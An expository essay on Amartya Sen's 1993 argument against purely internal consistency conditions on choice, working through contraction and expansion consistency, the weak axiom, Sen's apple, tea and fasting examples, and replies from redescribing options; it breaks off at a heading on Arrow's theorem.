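# Amartya Sen's "Internal Consistency of Choice": the argument, the examples and the replies

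## Choice functions and the idea that rationality is consistency

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (*Econometrica*, May 1993), Amartya Sen argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Much of the work in economics and decision theory had relied on the opposite assumption, and Sen called the idea of a purely internal consistency "essentially confused". The paper's main formal result extends Arrow's General Possibility Theorem, a result on the limits of combining individual preferences into a social choice, so that it no longer needs any condition of internal consistency.

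In *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, an essay from the same decade, Sen mentioned that such conditions are used in decision theory, economics, game theory and social choice theory (the study of collective decisions). He listed several axioms, including some for choice under uncertainty, such as the "sure thing principle". His argument can be followed with much simpler axioms, which concern a person who knows what the options in a set are and picks from them.

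### Menus, choice functions and two conditions

Let X be a finite set of options. A menu is any non-empty set S of options from X that a person might face on one occasion. A choice function C assigns to each menu S a non-empty set C(S) of the options in S that the person picks or would accept. If C(S) has two members, she would be content with either. The function is defined for every menu she could face, including the many she never does face.

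This definition does not link the choice from one menu to the choice from another. Someone who chooses only the apple from {apple, pear} and only the pear from {apple, pear, orange} still has a well-defined choice function. To exclude this pattern, theorists must add a condition that links choices from different menus.

Contraction consistency, which Sen labelled property alpha, requires that a chooser who accepts an option from a menu also accept it from any smaller menu that is drawn from the first and still contains the option. In symbols, if x ∈ C(T) and x ∈ S ⊆ T, then x ∈ C(S). Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, a close study of Sen's paper, gives the example of a person who chooses an apple from {apple, pear, orange} and so also chooses an apple from {apple, pear}. An older name for the requirement is Chernoff's condition. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu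 (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, state it in terms of rejection: if someone accepts x and rejects y from a small menu, she must not accept y from a larger menu that includes the small one.

Expansion consistency, or property gamma, goes from smaller menus to larger ones. If the chooser accepts an option from each of several menus, she must also accept it from the menu that combines them. For two menus S and T, this means that if x ∈ C(S) and x ∈ C(T), then x ∈ C(S ∪ T). A person who accepts the apple from {apple, pear} and again from {apple, orange} must accept it from {apple, pear, orange}.

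Neither condition implies the other, although they sound equivalent. For example, suppose two people, Iris and Karl, choose among a, b and c.

| Menu | Iris accepts | Karl accepts |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | a, b | a |
| {b, c} | b, c | b |
| {a, c} | a, c | c |
| {a, b, c} | b, c | a |

Iris satisfies contraction consistency. She accepts b and c from the full menu, and she accepts each of them from every pair that contains it. She rejects a from the full menu, so contraction consistency doesn't restrict whether she accepts a from smaller menus. She violates expansion consistency, though, because she accepts a from {a, b} and from {a, c} but not from their union, {a, b, c}.

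Karl chooses in a cycle, taking a over b, b over c and c over a. No option wins both of its pairs, so expansion consistency never applies and he satisfies it trivially. He violates contraction consistency, because he picks a from the full menu but rejects it from {a, c}. Any other pick from the full menu would also violate it, since each option loses to one of the others.

A third condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, applies to any two menus that share at least two options, even if neither menu contains the other. If the chooser accepts x and rejects y from one menu, she must not accept y and reject x from another menu that contains both. In symbols, no menus S and T that both contain x and y may have x ∈ C(S), y ∉ C(S), y ∈ C(T) and x ∉ C(T).

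If someone always chooses exactly one option, contraction consistency implies the weak axiom. Suppose she violated the axiom by picking x from S and a different option y from T, where both menus contain both options. Contraction consistency would then require her to pick both x and y from {x, y}, but she picks only one. When ties are allowed, whether someone satisfies the weak axiom can depend on how it is stated. Iris satisfies the form given above, since she never accepts a while rejecting b or c. Bhattacharyya and colleagues use a stricter form, on which a person who accepts x and rejects y from one menu may not accept y from any menu containing x, even alongside x. Iris fails that version because she accepts b and rejects a from the full menu, then accepts both from the pair {a, b}.

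### The equivalence result of 1971

In an older and more familiar picture of rational choice, the chooser ranks the options and takes the best from whatever menu she meets, without comparing menus. A choice function fits this picture, and is called binary, if there is one fixed relation R between options (read "x R y" as "x is at least as good as y") such that, for every menu S, C(S) consists of exactly those members of S that stand in R to all members of S.

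Sen proved in 1971 that a choice function defined on all non-empty menus from a finite set can be rationalized by a binary preference relation exactly when it satisfies both contraction and expansion consistency. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009), a paper on collective choice, starts from this equivalence and describes the assumption that choice should be rationalizable in this way as common in modern microeconomics.

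To prove this, we first assume that the choice function is binary. If x is at least as good as everything in a large menu, it is at least as good as everything in any part of that menu, which gives contraction consistency. If x is at least as good as everything in S and everything in T, it is at least as good as everything in their union, which gives expansion consistency. For the converse, we assume both conditions and define x R y to mean that the chooser accepts x from {x, y}. If she accepts x from a menu S, contraction consistency implies that she accepts x from every pair {x, y} with y in S, so x R y for every y in S. In the other direction, if x R y for every y in S, she accepts x from each of those pairs. The union of these pairs is S, so expansion consistency implies that she accepts x from S. C(S) is therefore exactly the set of R-best options in S.

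Satisfying both conditions greatly limits how a person can choose. With ten options, there are 45 pairs and 968 larger menus, and the person's choices from the pairs determine their choices from all the larger menus.

The relation R need not be a full ordering, because it need not be transitive. Someone who notices only large differences may find a and b equally good, and b and c equally good, yet prefer a to c. From {a, b, c} she accepts a and b, and her choice function is still binary. A transitive ranking requires a stronger condition. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite Richter's 1966 result that choices fit a single ordering exactly when they satisfy the "congruence axiom", which excludes reversals even along a chain of choices (x over y, y over z, and so on). But as Baccelli points out, contraction consistency is necessary whether or not theorists require the relation to be transitive,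 and it is the weakest of the classical conditions. An objection to it therefore applies to all the stronger conditions that entail it, which is why Sen aims his examples at it.

A result like this could change what people took rationality to be. Calling someone's choices rational had meant roughly that they served her preferences, and checking this required some account of those preferences. Now one could check the choices against each other, and they would pass if and only if there was a relation that they maximised. Baccelli describes this as a shift from vertical coherence, which holds between a single choice and the desires and beliefs behind it, to horizontal coherence, which holds between one choice and another. The formal results on horizontal coherence were so exact that theorists could wonder whether they still needed vertical coherence at all.

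Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, draws the same contrast by what each theory takes as primitive. Classical utility theory starts with preference, which has some content of its own, such as pleasure or satisfaction, and choices are consistent if they maximise it. Revealed preference theory starts with choice. "Preference" becomes a formal representation of choice, and consistency becomes a property of choice itself. On this approach, a person who violates the weak axiom counts as inconsistent, and therefore irrational, whatever her motives.

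### The case for a theory without motives

This second approach began with a complaint about evidence. Economists in the 1930s had largely given up on utility as a measurable quantity of satisfaction, but they still derived the demand for goods from assumptions about the rates at which a consumer would be willing to trade one good for another. In 1938 Samuelson objected that if the only reason to believe those assumptions was that they led to demand behaviour that seemed plausible, the argument was circular. Even the most modern analysis, he wrote, "shows vestigial traces of the utility concept", and he set out to develop a theory of consumer behaviour without them. He used the weak axiom to do this, because it places a restriction directly on what people buy without referring to what they feel.

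In 1949 Ian Little called Samuelson's formulation "scientifically more respectable" because, when a person behaves consistently, an economist should be able to explain what she does "without reference to anything other than behavior" (quoted in Martins 2007, *Neuroeconomics, Rationality and Preference Formation*). This claim has substance because, given both consistency conditions, a person's choices from pairs determine her choices from every larger menu. An observer who knows these choices can therefore predict what she will order from a longer list without knowing why she prefers fish to steak.

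The weak axiom can also be tested by observing what people choose. Two observations are enough to cast doubt on it, if a person takes x and leaves y from one menu but takes y and leaves x from another. The test requires no questionnaire or theory of the mind. It is not quite conclusive, because an observer sees which option a person takes but not which others she would have accepted, so a reversal may only mean that she was indifferent between the two. For economists who distrusted introspection, a hypothesis that two purchases could count against was a clear advance on one about satisfactions that nobody could observe.

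Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish two uses of the consistency conditions. Theorists use them as hypotheses about how people choose, and also as requirements that any rational person's choices must meet. If people's choices violate a condition, the first use implies that the theory is wrong about them, while the second implies that they have chosen irrationally. Testability supports only the first use. Samuelson's and Little's reasons for keeping psychology out concern good scientific practice, and do not show that someone who breaks the weak axiom has made a mistake. To conclude that, one must find the condition compelling in its own right.

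Many people find contraction consistency compelling. Baccelli, who goes on to defend part of Sen's position, grants that it seems hard to resist as a norm, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues call it highly plausible at first sight. Gray puts it as a slogan in the teaching slides *Choice Functions and Revealed Preference*: "you cannot turn a winner into a loser by taking away other options." The tallest pupil in a school is also the tallest in her class. Similarly, if someone chooses an apple over a pear and an orange, removing the orange, which she wasn't going to take, seems to give her no reason to switch to the pear.

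The inference is safe for height because a pupil's height doesn't depend on who else is in the room. It carries over to choice if an option's merits don't depend on what other options are available. Sen's examples, which involve an apple in a fruit basket, an invitation to tea and a fast, are all meant to be cases where the merits do depend on the other options.

It is debatable how far the economists who built this theory held the view that Sen attacks. Baccelli calls the view widespread but elusive. He says that commentators usually trace it to methodological remarks made in passing in technical papers, and that historians dispute whether it drove the research at all. The technical problems also had purposes independent of that view. Samuelson and Houthakker wanted to know which demand functions could come from maximising a utility function, and the answer gave ordinal utility theory observable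 consequences. Arrow in 1959 and Sen in 1971 asked the more general question of which choice functions could come from maximising a preference relation, and the answer served to define rationality for choices as opposed to preferences. One can value both results and still think that Little's remark is an overstatement.

Sen had long been in that position. Two years after the equivalence result, he published *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), which questioned whether economists could infer preferences from choices as the revealed preference programme supposed. Baccelli treats that article as the origin of the whole critical literature on the subject. The 1993 paper turns from preference to rationality. Someone who has given up on learning what people prefer might still think that people's choices can contradict one another, as two statements can, but Sen denies even this more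 modest idea.

To state his denial, Sen needed a neutral term for the conditions, so he called any formal relation between choices from different menus, including contraction consistency, an "internal correspondence". Anyone can check from a choice function alone whether it exhibits such a correspondence, as with Iris and Karl above. "Internal consistency" is the further claim that consistency itself requires the correspondence, without reference to what the chooser is trying to do. Baccelli observes that Sen objects to this use of the conditions, not to their content. The 1971 theorem holds whether or not his objection succeeds.

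## Sen's argument and his three examples

### Why choices are unlike statements

Gekker (2002), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning and the Foundations of Rational Choice*, reports Sen's complaint that choice theorists had tacitly assumed that two acts of choice can agree or conflict on their own, as two statements can. For example, anyone who understands "it is raining" and "it is not raining" can see that they contradict each other, without knowing who said them or why.

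Suppose someone chooses x from {x, y} and later chooses y from {x, y, z}. These choices cannot contradict each other by themselves, because a choice is neither true nor false. To find a contradiction, an observer must first turn them into statements. He might infer from the first choice that she thinks x better than y, and from the second that she thinks y better than x. These statements conflict, but he reached them by assuming that she picks whatever she thinks better and that her opinion of x and y stays the same when z becomes available. He cannot tell from her choice function whether either assumption holds, because both concern what she is trying to do.

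Choices can still be inconsistent once we know what a person wants. If a woman's only aim at dinner is to eat as much fruit as she can, then leaving an apple in one basket and taking an apple from another cannot both serve that aim. We can call these choices inconsistent only because we know her aim.

### Two theses in one argument

The reversal between x and y breaks an internal correspondence. Whether it also shows inconsistency is disputed, and Baccelli finds two theses in Sen's answer. The negative thesis is that there is no internal correspondence, however weak, that every rational chooser must satisfy. The positive thesis is that judging whether choices are consistent always depends on something outside the choices themselves.

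As Baccelli points out, the positive thesis does not entail the negative one. Even if nobody can judge a person's choices without considering her aims, some condition might still hold whatever reasonable aims she has. The negative thesis does not entail the positive one either. A counterexample to contraction consistency shows that this condition has exceptions, but leaves open how to recognise them.

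Sen defends both theses with the same examples. In each, a person's choices violate contraction consistency, and Sen gives a reason that makes them sensible. If the reason is good, the condition has an exception, which supports the negative thesis. We also need to know the reason before we can tell whether the choices are sensible, and this supports the positive thesis.

Baccelli sharpens this second kind of support by imagining a twin for each of Sen's choosers. The twin has the same choice function and the same initial beliefs, but lacks the motive. A polite guest, for example, leaves the only apple in a basket but takes one when there are two. Her twin does the same, although he cares nothing for manners and has no other reason to treat the baskets differently. Only her choices make sense, and since their choice functions are identical, something other than the choice function must explain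 the difference.

Sen argues that a person can break contraction consistency without being inconsistent. Baccelli notes that Sen takes no position on whether a person can satisfy the condition and still be inconsistent. (The apple case suggests that she can at least fail by her own standards. A guest who wants to be polite but takes an apple from each basket satisfies contraction consistency and breaks her own rule.) In his later essay on whether the idea of internal consistency is bizarre, Sen accepts that there are pragmatic reasons to use the conditions, but he thinks any attempt to justify or interpret them without an external reference is bound to fail.

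### The pattern that the examples share

All three examples have the same form:

C({x, y}) = {x} and C({x, y, z}) = {y}.

| Example | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | taking nothing | an apple | a second apple |
| Information | tea at an acquaintance's home | not going | cocaine at the acquaintance's home |
| Freedom | eating a little | not eating | eating well |

The pattern breaks contraction consistency in four short steps:

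1. The chooser accepts y from {x, y, z}.
2. The smaller menu {x, y} is part of {x, y, z} and still contains y.
3. Contraction consistency therefore requires her to accept y from {x, y}.
4. She accepts only x from {x, y}.

It also breaks the weak axiom of revealed preference. Let the menus S and T be {x, y} and {x, y, z}. She accepts x and rejects y from S, but accepts y and rejects x from T, which the axiom forbids.

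Allowing for ties does not explain her choices, because she rejects y outright from one menu and x outright from the other. Bhattacharyya and colleagues observe that such choices violate even a weaker requirement than contraction consistency, one that rules out only these outright reversals when a menu grows. By the 1971 result, no fixed relation between pairs of options can produce these choices.

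### Politeness: the last apple and the largest slice

In Sen's first example, which Bossert and Suzumura quote in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (2008), a woman at a dinner table can take the last apple in the fruit basket (y) or take nothing (x). She would like the apple but "decides to behave decently and picks nothing". If the basket also held a second apple (z), one of the two would be "decently choosable", in Sen's phrase, because she could take it without breaking any rule of good behaviour.

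Her choices also break expansion consistency. If z had been the only apple in the basket, she would have followed the same rule and taken nothing. So she chooses x from both {x, y} and {x, z}. Expansion consistency requires her to accept x from the combined menu {x, y, z} too, but there she takes an apple. This holds even if she finds the two apples equally good and would accept either, because she still rejects taking nothing. She therefore fails both of the conditions that together make a choice function binary.

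Sen varied the example with slices of cake. A guest wants as large a slice as possible but thinks it rude to take the largest. Offered slices of 60 and 80 grams, she takes the 60. If the host adds a 100-gram slice, she takes the 80, and if he then adds a 120-gram slice, she takes the 100. Baccelli writes out this series for any number of slices. Each new largest slice moves her up to the next size, and each move breaks contraction consistency. The apple rule is less disruptive because once there are two apples, adding more gives the guest no new reason to change her mind.

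The cake example is useful because the guest's behaviour is so regular. Anyone who knew her rule could predict which slice she would take from any plate, yet her choices repeatedly violate the standard consistency conditions. Baccelli remarks that contraction consistency, applied to the slices themselves, seems to miss an especially obvious form of coherence. Sen calls such cases positional choice. The guest cares about the position of a slice or an apple relative to the others on offer, such as being the largest or the last, and this position changes with the menu.

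Fairness, like manners, can be a source of such rules. Bhattacharyya and colleagues trace the earliest counterexamples they know of to the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, who in 1957 described an arbitrator settling a dispute between two parties. The arbitrator considers how far each party falls short of the most she could have got from any available settlement. Suppose the parties can divide ten units of utility in any way, and he gives them five each, so that each falls five short. If we now remove every settlement that gives one of them, Ann, more than five, the even split is still available, but it would give Ann the most she could get, while the other party would still fall five short. If the arbitrator thinks both should bear some of the disappointment, he may move to a settlement that gives Ann four and the other party six. He has then rejected the even split from a smaller menu after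 choosing it from a larger one.

### Information: tea with an acquaintance

Sen's second example depends on what the chooser learns from the menu, rather than on a rule about it. A distant acquaintance invites someone to tea. She can accept (x) or not go (y), and she accepts. If the acquaintance had offered her a choice of tea, cocaine (z) or not going, she might well have stayed away. The tea would be no worse and she would not want the cocaine, but she would have learned something about the acquaintance that made her no longer want to spend the afternoon there. Bossert and Suzumura note that Sen called this the "epistemic value" of a menu, meaning what a person can learn from which options are on it.

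Luce and Raiffa also gave an example of this kind, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues retell. A customer reads a menu with two dishes, steak and fish, and orders fish. The waiter then tells him that frogs' legs and fried snails are also available but were left off the menu by mistake. The customer changes his order to steak. He likes a good steak, but he thinks that a mediocre restaurant would not know how to cook one. In his experience, only good restaurants serve frogs' legs and snails, so the waiter's news makes him trust the kitchen. In the notation above, fish is x, steak is y, and the dishes he never orders are z.

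The news improves the diner's opinion of the option he switches to, but worsens the guest's opinion of the option she abandons. Baccelli also points out that the diner knows from the start that he is unsure about the restaurant, whereas the guest may not have had any doubts about the acquaintance until the offer of cocaine reminded her how little she knew about them.

Explaining the guest's choices requires mentioning her values as well as her beliefs. Her new belief changes her choice only because she cares about the company she keeps. An otherwise identical guest who learned the same thing from the larger menu but did not mind would have no reason to stay away. Sen's positive thesis therefore applies to this example as much as to the apple example.

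### Freedom: fasting and starving

The third example concerns a person who wants to fast. If he can eat well (z), eat a little and stay partly hungry (x), or not eat (y), he does not eat. If he can no longer eat well, he may eat a little. Not eating is possible in both cases, but the point of doing it has changed, because refusing a few mouthfuls when there is nothing else is a much less clear act of self-denial than refusing a good meal.

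Sen had published this idea, or something close to it, before the 1993 paper. In *Freedom of Choice*, a lecture to the European Economic Association in Copenhagen, Sen (1987) used fasting to question how economists value opportunities. In standard theory, a consumer's opportunities matter only because of what she picks from them, so she would be just as well off if every option except her favourite disappeared. Sen replied that choosing may itself be a valuable part of a person's life, and that "doing x and choosing to do x" are in general not equivalent. A person who fasts and a person who starves because he has no food both go without eating, but only the one who fasts could have eaten. "Self-denial is not possible when there is nothing to sacrifice," Sen wrote. Someone may prefer fasting to eating normally and still dislike starving, so he loses something if the meal he would have refused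 is no longer available.

Sen wrote x/S for choosing x from the menu S. If S shrinks to T and the person still takes x, the outcome changes from x/S to x/T, and the person may value the two differently. In the same lecture, Sen argued that people who value freedom may break contraction consistency if we describe options in the ordinary way. If we describe them as x/S and x/T, nobody can break it, because no option appears on two menus. He concluded that the condition is of little use under either description.

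The lecture also contains a political example with the same pattern. Sen imagined choosing to read *The Times* when he could have read other newspapers or none. If the government banned every paper except *The Times*, he might prefer to read nothing. He may be protesting against the government, in which case his choice could be a message to someone. Baccelli notes that the fasting example largely avoids this complication, since even a hermit with no audience could care about the difference between fasting and going hungry.

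Unlike the polite guest, the person who fasts need not break expansion consistency. Suppose he prefers eating well to eating a little when he has to eat something. He refuses food when the alternative is eating well, eats a little when the alternative is eating nothing, and eats well when the alternative is eating a little. These choices form a cycle. Together with his choice to fast when all three options are available, they match Karl's choices in the earlier table, which satisfied expansion consistency. All three examples must break contraction consistency, whatever else we assume about the person.

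In the lecture, Sen refers to his presidential address to the Econometric Society, which he gave in 1984 under the title "Consistency" and expected to publish in *Econometrica*. Bossert and Suzumura identify the 1993 paper as that address. Sen was therefore working on freedom and on the consistency conditions in the same period, and in the lecture he presents the problem with contraction consistency as one result of taking freedom seriously.

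### Three reasons, and how they differ from framing

All three examples are cases of menu dependence, in which the ranking of two options varies with what else is on the menu. But the menu matters for a different reason in each. The polite guest follows a rule that refers to the menu, the tea guest forms a belief because of it, and the person who fasts values having had a better option.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish the apple example from the tea example by asking whether one can state the chooser's criterion without mentioning a menu. "Avoid the company of people who use cocaine" mentions no menu, and the guest could have applied it to the original invitation if she had known enough. "Do not take the last apple" makes no sense without some reference to the other fruit in the basket. This suggests testing the examples by giving each guest full information in advance. The tea guest,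 knowing all about her acquaintance, will decline both invitations, so the reversal will disappear. The polite guest will still leave the apple when it is the last one, even if she knows everything about it.

Like the polite guest, the person who fasts would not change his mind if he had more information. The guest would enjoy the apple just as much from either basket, but a rule of manners stops her from taking it from one of them. No rule stops the person who fasts from going without food when there is little to eat, but he has less reason to do so, because not eating is no longer the fast he valued.

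These reversals differ from framing effects, in which people respond differently to two descriptions of the same decision. For example, a patient might agree to an operation when the surgeon says that 90 per cent of patients survive it, but refuse when she says that 10 per cent die. His options and chances are the same in both cases, and it is hard to see what could justify his change of mind. If Sen's examples were like this, they would show a common human weakness but would not threaten contraction consistency as a standard of rationality.

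Sen denies that his examples are framing effects, because framing changes only the presentation of a decision, whereas in his examples the decision itself changes. There really is a second apple in the basket, or a good meal that the person could have eaten. Formally, the patient both accepts and refuses the operation when facing the same menu, so no choice function can describe him. Sen's choosers give one answer for each menu and break a condition only when we compare their answers across menus. A patient who hears both descriptions together has good reason to revise one of his answers, but the polite guest can look at the two baskets side by side and stand by both of her choices.

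## Whether describing the options more fully saves the conditions

According to the main reply to Sen, his choosers are sensible but don't break the conditions; they only seem to because their options are described incompletely. The polite guest takes an apple when there are two but leaves the last one, and calling both options "an apple" omits the difference she cares about. If taking the last apple and taking one of two are separate options, she never rejects from one basket what she accepts from another.

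In *Choosing and Describing*, Neumann (2007) replies that Sen's descriptions in the cake example omit features crucial to the choice, and that the inconsistencies disappear once the descriptions include every feature that matters to it. To keep the guest's manners out of the description of the cake, Neumann admits only the non-normative features that the guest needs to apply her rule. A slice can therefore be described as "the second-largest slice", which can be identified by weighing, but not as "the polite slice". Neumann describes the resulting idea of consistency as clearer and more resilient, but "less aggressive".

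### Weight and rank

Suppose a plate holds slices of 100 and 150 grams, and the guest takes the 100-gram slice. The host then adds a 200-gram slice, and she takes the 150-gram one. If we describe the slices by weight, she breaks contraction consistency, as she does in Sen's version.

If we describe the slices by rank, she takes the second-largest slice both times. The first menu is {largest, second largest} and the second is {largest, second largest, third largest}. Since the first menu is part of the second, and she takes the second-largest slice from the larger menu, contraction consistency requires her to accept it from the smaller menu too, and she does.

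Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, object that this redescription makes the menus impossible to compare, so the condition holds only vacuously. That seems wrong, because every rank on the smaller plate also appears on the larger one. Baccelli himself wrote in 2013 that describing the slices by rank still allows a real test of the condition. A second guest, Leo, who likes 150-gram slices best and doesn't care about manners, could fail this test.

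| Slices on the plate | Polite guest takes | Leo takes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 g, 150 g | 100 g (second largest) | 150 g (largest) |
| 100 g, 150 g, 200 g | 150 g (second largest) | 150 g (second largest) |

Leo's choices are consistent if the slices are described by weight but not if they are described by rank, because he accepts the second-largest slice when there are three and rejects it when there are two. The reverse is true of the polite guest. An observer could use whichever description makes each guest consistent, but only people who are inconsistent under both descriptions would then violate the condition. To justify using rank for the polite guest and weight for Leo, the observer needs to know that she cares about manners and he cares about size.

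Describing slices by rank also removes some of the menus that the 1971 equivalence result requires. That result assumes the person could face every pair of options, but no plate can offer a second-largest and a third-largest slice without a largest one.

### Baccelli's treatment of the three examples

Baccelli looks for the right description separately in each example. In the tea example, he thinks the reversal depends on the order in which the guest sees the menus. If she first hears about the tea and later about the cocaine, she accepts the tea and then declines it. If she hears about both before her acquaintance offers only tea, she will probably decline, because she knows about the cocaine. The same is true if she sees both menus together or may revise her first answer. A choice function is defined on a set of menus, not on a sequence of them, so Baccelli argues that we should record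 her choices only after she has learned everything she can from the menus. Her choices then satisfy contraction consistency.

A defender of Sen could answer that a choice function also describes what a person would do if she faced each menu alone. On that reading, the guest who hears only about the tea never learns about the cocaine, and the reversal remains. Baccelli is interested in the choices the guest would stand by on reflection. This is a reasonable standard for rationality, but stricter than the formal definition.

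Another way to handle the tea example doesn't require the guest to know everything in advance. Baccelli and Mongin take it from a model by the economist Walter Bossert. Accepting the first invitation might mean tea in a home where nobody uses cocaine, or in one where somebody does. The offer of cocaine rules out the first possibility, so accepting tea becomes a different option. A single ranking can then explain both choices. She prefers the uncertain tea to staying away, and prefers staying away to tea where she knows there is cocaine. But contraction consistency no longer links the two menus, because the uncertain tea appears only on the smaller one.

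Baccelli argues that the person who fasts is really choosing between menus. Because he wants his hunger to be his own doing, he would choose to face {eating a little, not eating, eating well} rather than {eating a little, not eating}. He would still avoid the menu with little food if a third menu offered even more. These choices between menus satisfy contraction consistency. But he may have no say in which menu he faces, and his choices from the menus still show the reversal. Baccelli accepts that his redescription doesn't entirely remove the original violation.

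Baccelli finds the apple example the purest of the three, because it doesn't depend on the order of the menus. He suggests describing the options as the guest thinks of them. To her, the apple she takes from a basket of two is "a second apple", which the smaller basket doesn't contain. But her view of the options may depend on more than the basket. She can politely take the last apple if the host has already had some fruit, but otherwise she leaves it. She makes different choices from the same basket, so no choice function on baskets of fruit can describe her behaviour. Baccelli notes that Sen could have used this to press his objection further, since her behaviour is still coherent, but he thinks it suggests instead that the list of options was wrong from the start.

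He therefore doubts Sen's negative thesis that there is no internal correspondence every rational chooser must satisfy. He suggests instead that every coherent chooser satisfies contraction consistency with respect to some objects of choice, but we can't say in advance whether these will be slices, ranks or whole menus.

The same analysis strengthens Sen's positive thesis, that judging consistency requires something outside the choices. In Baccelli's treatment, we need to know something about a person's preferences even to list her options. He calls this a trap for anyone who believes in purely internal consistency. Such a person needs contraction consistency to hold in general, but can defend it against the examples only by appealing to what the choosers care about.

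### When the conditions exclude nothing

We can make any violation disappear if we may describe the options as fully as we like. Sen noted in his lecture on freedom that contraction consistency "demands nothing at all" once every x/S (x chosen from the menu S) counts as a separate option.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that the weak axiom, and even the requirement of a single ordering, also become impossible to violate. Suppose someone picks from every menu by rolling dice. We put every x/S that she picked in a top class and every x/S that she left in a bottom class. On each menu, the options she picked are then exactly the best ones, so she counts as maximising a ranking. We can do this for any choices, so we learn nothing about her from her passing the test.

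Baccelli and Mongin want a redescription to achieve more than this. If a condition is a basic norm of rationality and the puzzling choices are rational, they argue, the condition should require those choices, not merely allow them. They conclude that redescription protects contraction consistency from Sen's examples only trivially. But the rank description of the cake seems to meet their standard. If the guest takes the second-largest of three slices, contraction consistency requires her to take the second-largest of two. That is the 100-gram slice, the choice that violated the condition when the slices were described by weight.

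Sen accepted that a fuller description is sometimes all we need. In an example from the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch, a man's wife offers him a choice of two cakes, and he wants to leave her the one she likes better. He seems to choose against his own taste if we list only the cake he takes, but once we list who eats which cake, we can see that he picks the division he prefers. This description doesn't mention the menu, so the same division could be available on other occasions and the conditions would still restrict what he does. The polite guest is a harder case because her rule is about the menu.

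### Counting only the differences that matter

Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose a middle course, treating x from one menu and x from another as the same option unless the two differ in a feature that the chooser's criterion refers to. Formally, for each option x, they introduce an equivalence relation on the pairs (x, A), where A is any menu that contains x. If (x, A) and (x, B) are equivalent, choosing x from A does not differ from choosing x from B in any relevant respect. Each new option is x paired with one of these equivalence classes.

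Two options can be equally good without being indistinguishable in this sense. Suppose a guest thinks it rude to take the only pear, and just as rude to take a pear when the hostess has said that she grew the apples herself. The two choices break the guest's rules to the same degree, but they count as different options because different facts make them rude.

In the cake example, the fuller description includes whether a slice is the largest on its plate. The 150-gram slice therefore becomes two options, one where it is the largest and one where it is not. The guest prefers any slice that isn't the largest to any slice that is, and she prefers heavier slices among those that aren't the largest. This ranking explains why she takes the 100-gram slice from the first plate and the 150-gram slice from the second.

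She could still break contraction consistency under this description. If the host removes the 100-gram slice from the plate of three, the 150-gram slice remains the same option because it is not the largest on either plate. She took it from the plate of three, so she must also accept it from the plate of two, and she would be inconsistent if she took only the 200-gram slice.

This method also has an advantage over describing slices by rank, which treats the 100-gram slice on one plate and the 150-gram slice on another as the same option. Bhattacharyya and colleagues split options but never merge them. They prove that anyone who satisfies one of the standard conditions under the original description still satisfies it under the new one. Leo therefore still counts as consistent, and the polite guest now does too.

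If every (x, A) is equivalent to every (x, B), the conditions reduce to the ordinary ones, which Sen's examples violate. If no two pairs are equivalent, each new option is on only one menu, and no choices can violate the conditions. Between these extremes, how restrictive the conditions are depends on the equivalence relations, which the framework takes as given.

This is why Bhattacharyya and colleagues think that their method supports Sen. A theorist can treat the last apple and one of two apples as different options only if she knows that the guest follows a rule about last apples. Even a plain list of fruit assumes that the guest cares only about which fruit she eats. When someone's choices violate a condition, then, she may be incoherent, but it is always possible that the list left out something she cares about. Because people can have indefinitely many concerns, an economist can conclude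 only that, if the list is complete, the choices are incoherent.

They add that theorists cannot avoid this by starting from preferences instead of choices. Before asking whether someone's preferences are transitive, we have to describe the options they rank, and this raises the same question about which differences to include.

I find their argument convincing as a defence of the positive thesis. It supports the negative thesis less well, because contraction consistency might still bind every rational person once we describe her options correctly.

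### Who decides which differences count

The dispute now depends on who decides which differences count, and whether anyone can do so without knowing the chooser's reasons. Baccelli and Mongin review three principles for distinguishing outcomes. Under John Broome's, two outcomes are distinct if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under James Dreier's, they are distinct if the person actually prefers one, and under Philip Pettit's, if they differ in properties that she desires or wants to avoid.

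Dreier objected to the first principle because a good reason may exist without being the person's own. If a guest leaves the last apple out of confusion, the fact that a polite guest would also have left it doesn't make the confused guest consistent. Baccelli and Mongin think this objection is right and favour the second principle, but note that it is often hard to find out how someone distinguishes outcomes. In simple cases like Sen's, we can ask the person. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, criticises the general practice of redescribing outcomes to protect the requirements of rationality, which people use to defend even transitivity.

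All three principles depend on something that a choice function doesn't contain, whether a justification, a preference between the finer outcomes or a desire for some property. Anyone who uses them to defend contraction consistency has therefore accepted Sen's positive thesis.

### Can the polite guest be led into a loss?

We might be able to judge whether people's choices are rational by looking at the results, without asking about their reasons. If someone's choices can lead her, step by step, to a result that she would have rejected at the start, she seems to have made a mistake whatever her motives. *Rational choice*, a manuscript, uses this idea to define a person's choices as rational if and only if no sequence of decisions could take her to an outcome that she would not have chosen from all the possible outcomes at once.

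One of its examples is a drinker who wants exactly one glass of wine when she can have none, one or two, but always takes two when the only options are one and two. At a party where she can take a first glass and then a second, she ends up with either none or two. If she can foresee this, she would pay the host to limit her to one glass. The definition allows some violations of contraction consistency, but not this one, which has the same form as Sen's examples (x is two glasses, y is one and z is none).

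The polite guest also fails this test if "an apple" is the same outcome however she gets it. Suppose the host has two apples, asks her which one to take away, and then offers her the other. She declines because it is the last one, although she would have taken an apple if both had been there. The host could then offer to put the second apple back for a penny. She might well pay, and would then have the same apple as a guest willing to take the last one, but a penny less.

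But the penny bought her a way to have an apple without being rude, which she values. To exploit her repeatedly, the host would have to return her to where she began, perhaps by removing the spare apple again and getting her to give hers back. If her rule is only about taking fruit, she will keep her apple. If she expects the host to remove the spare, she may regard her own apple as the last one and refuse to pay at all.

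The drinker gets nothing comparable for her money. She wanted one glass, could have stopped at one for free, and pays only to prevent herself from taking another. The argument from losing trades therefore applies to her but not to the polite guest, and we can tell the two apart only because we know what each wants.

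## Choice theory and Arrow's theorem without the conditions

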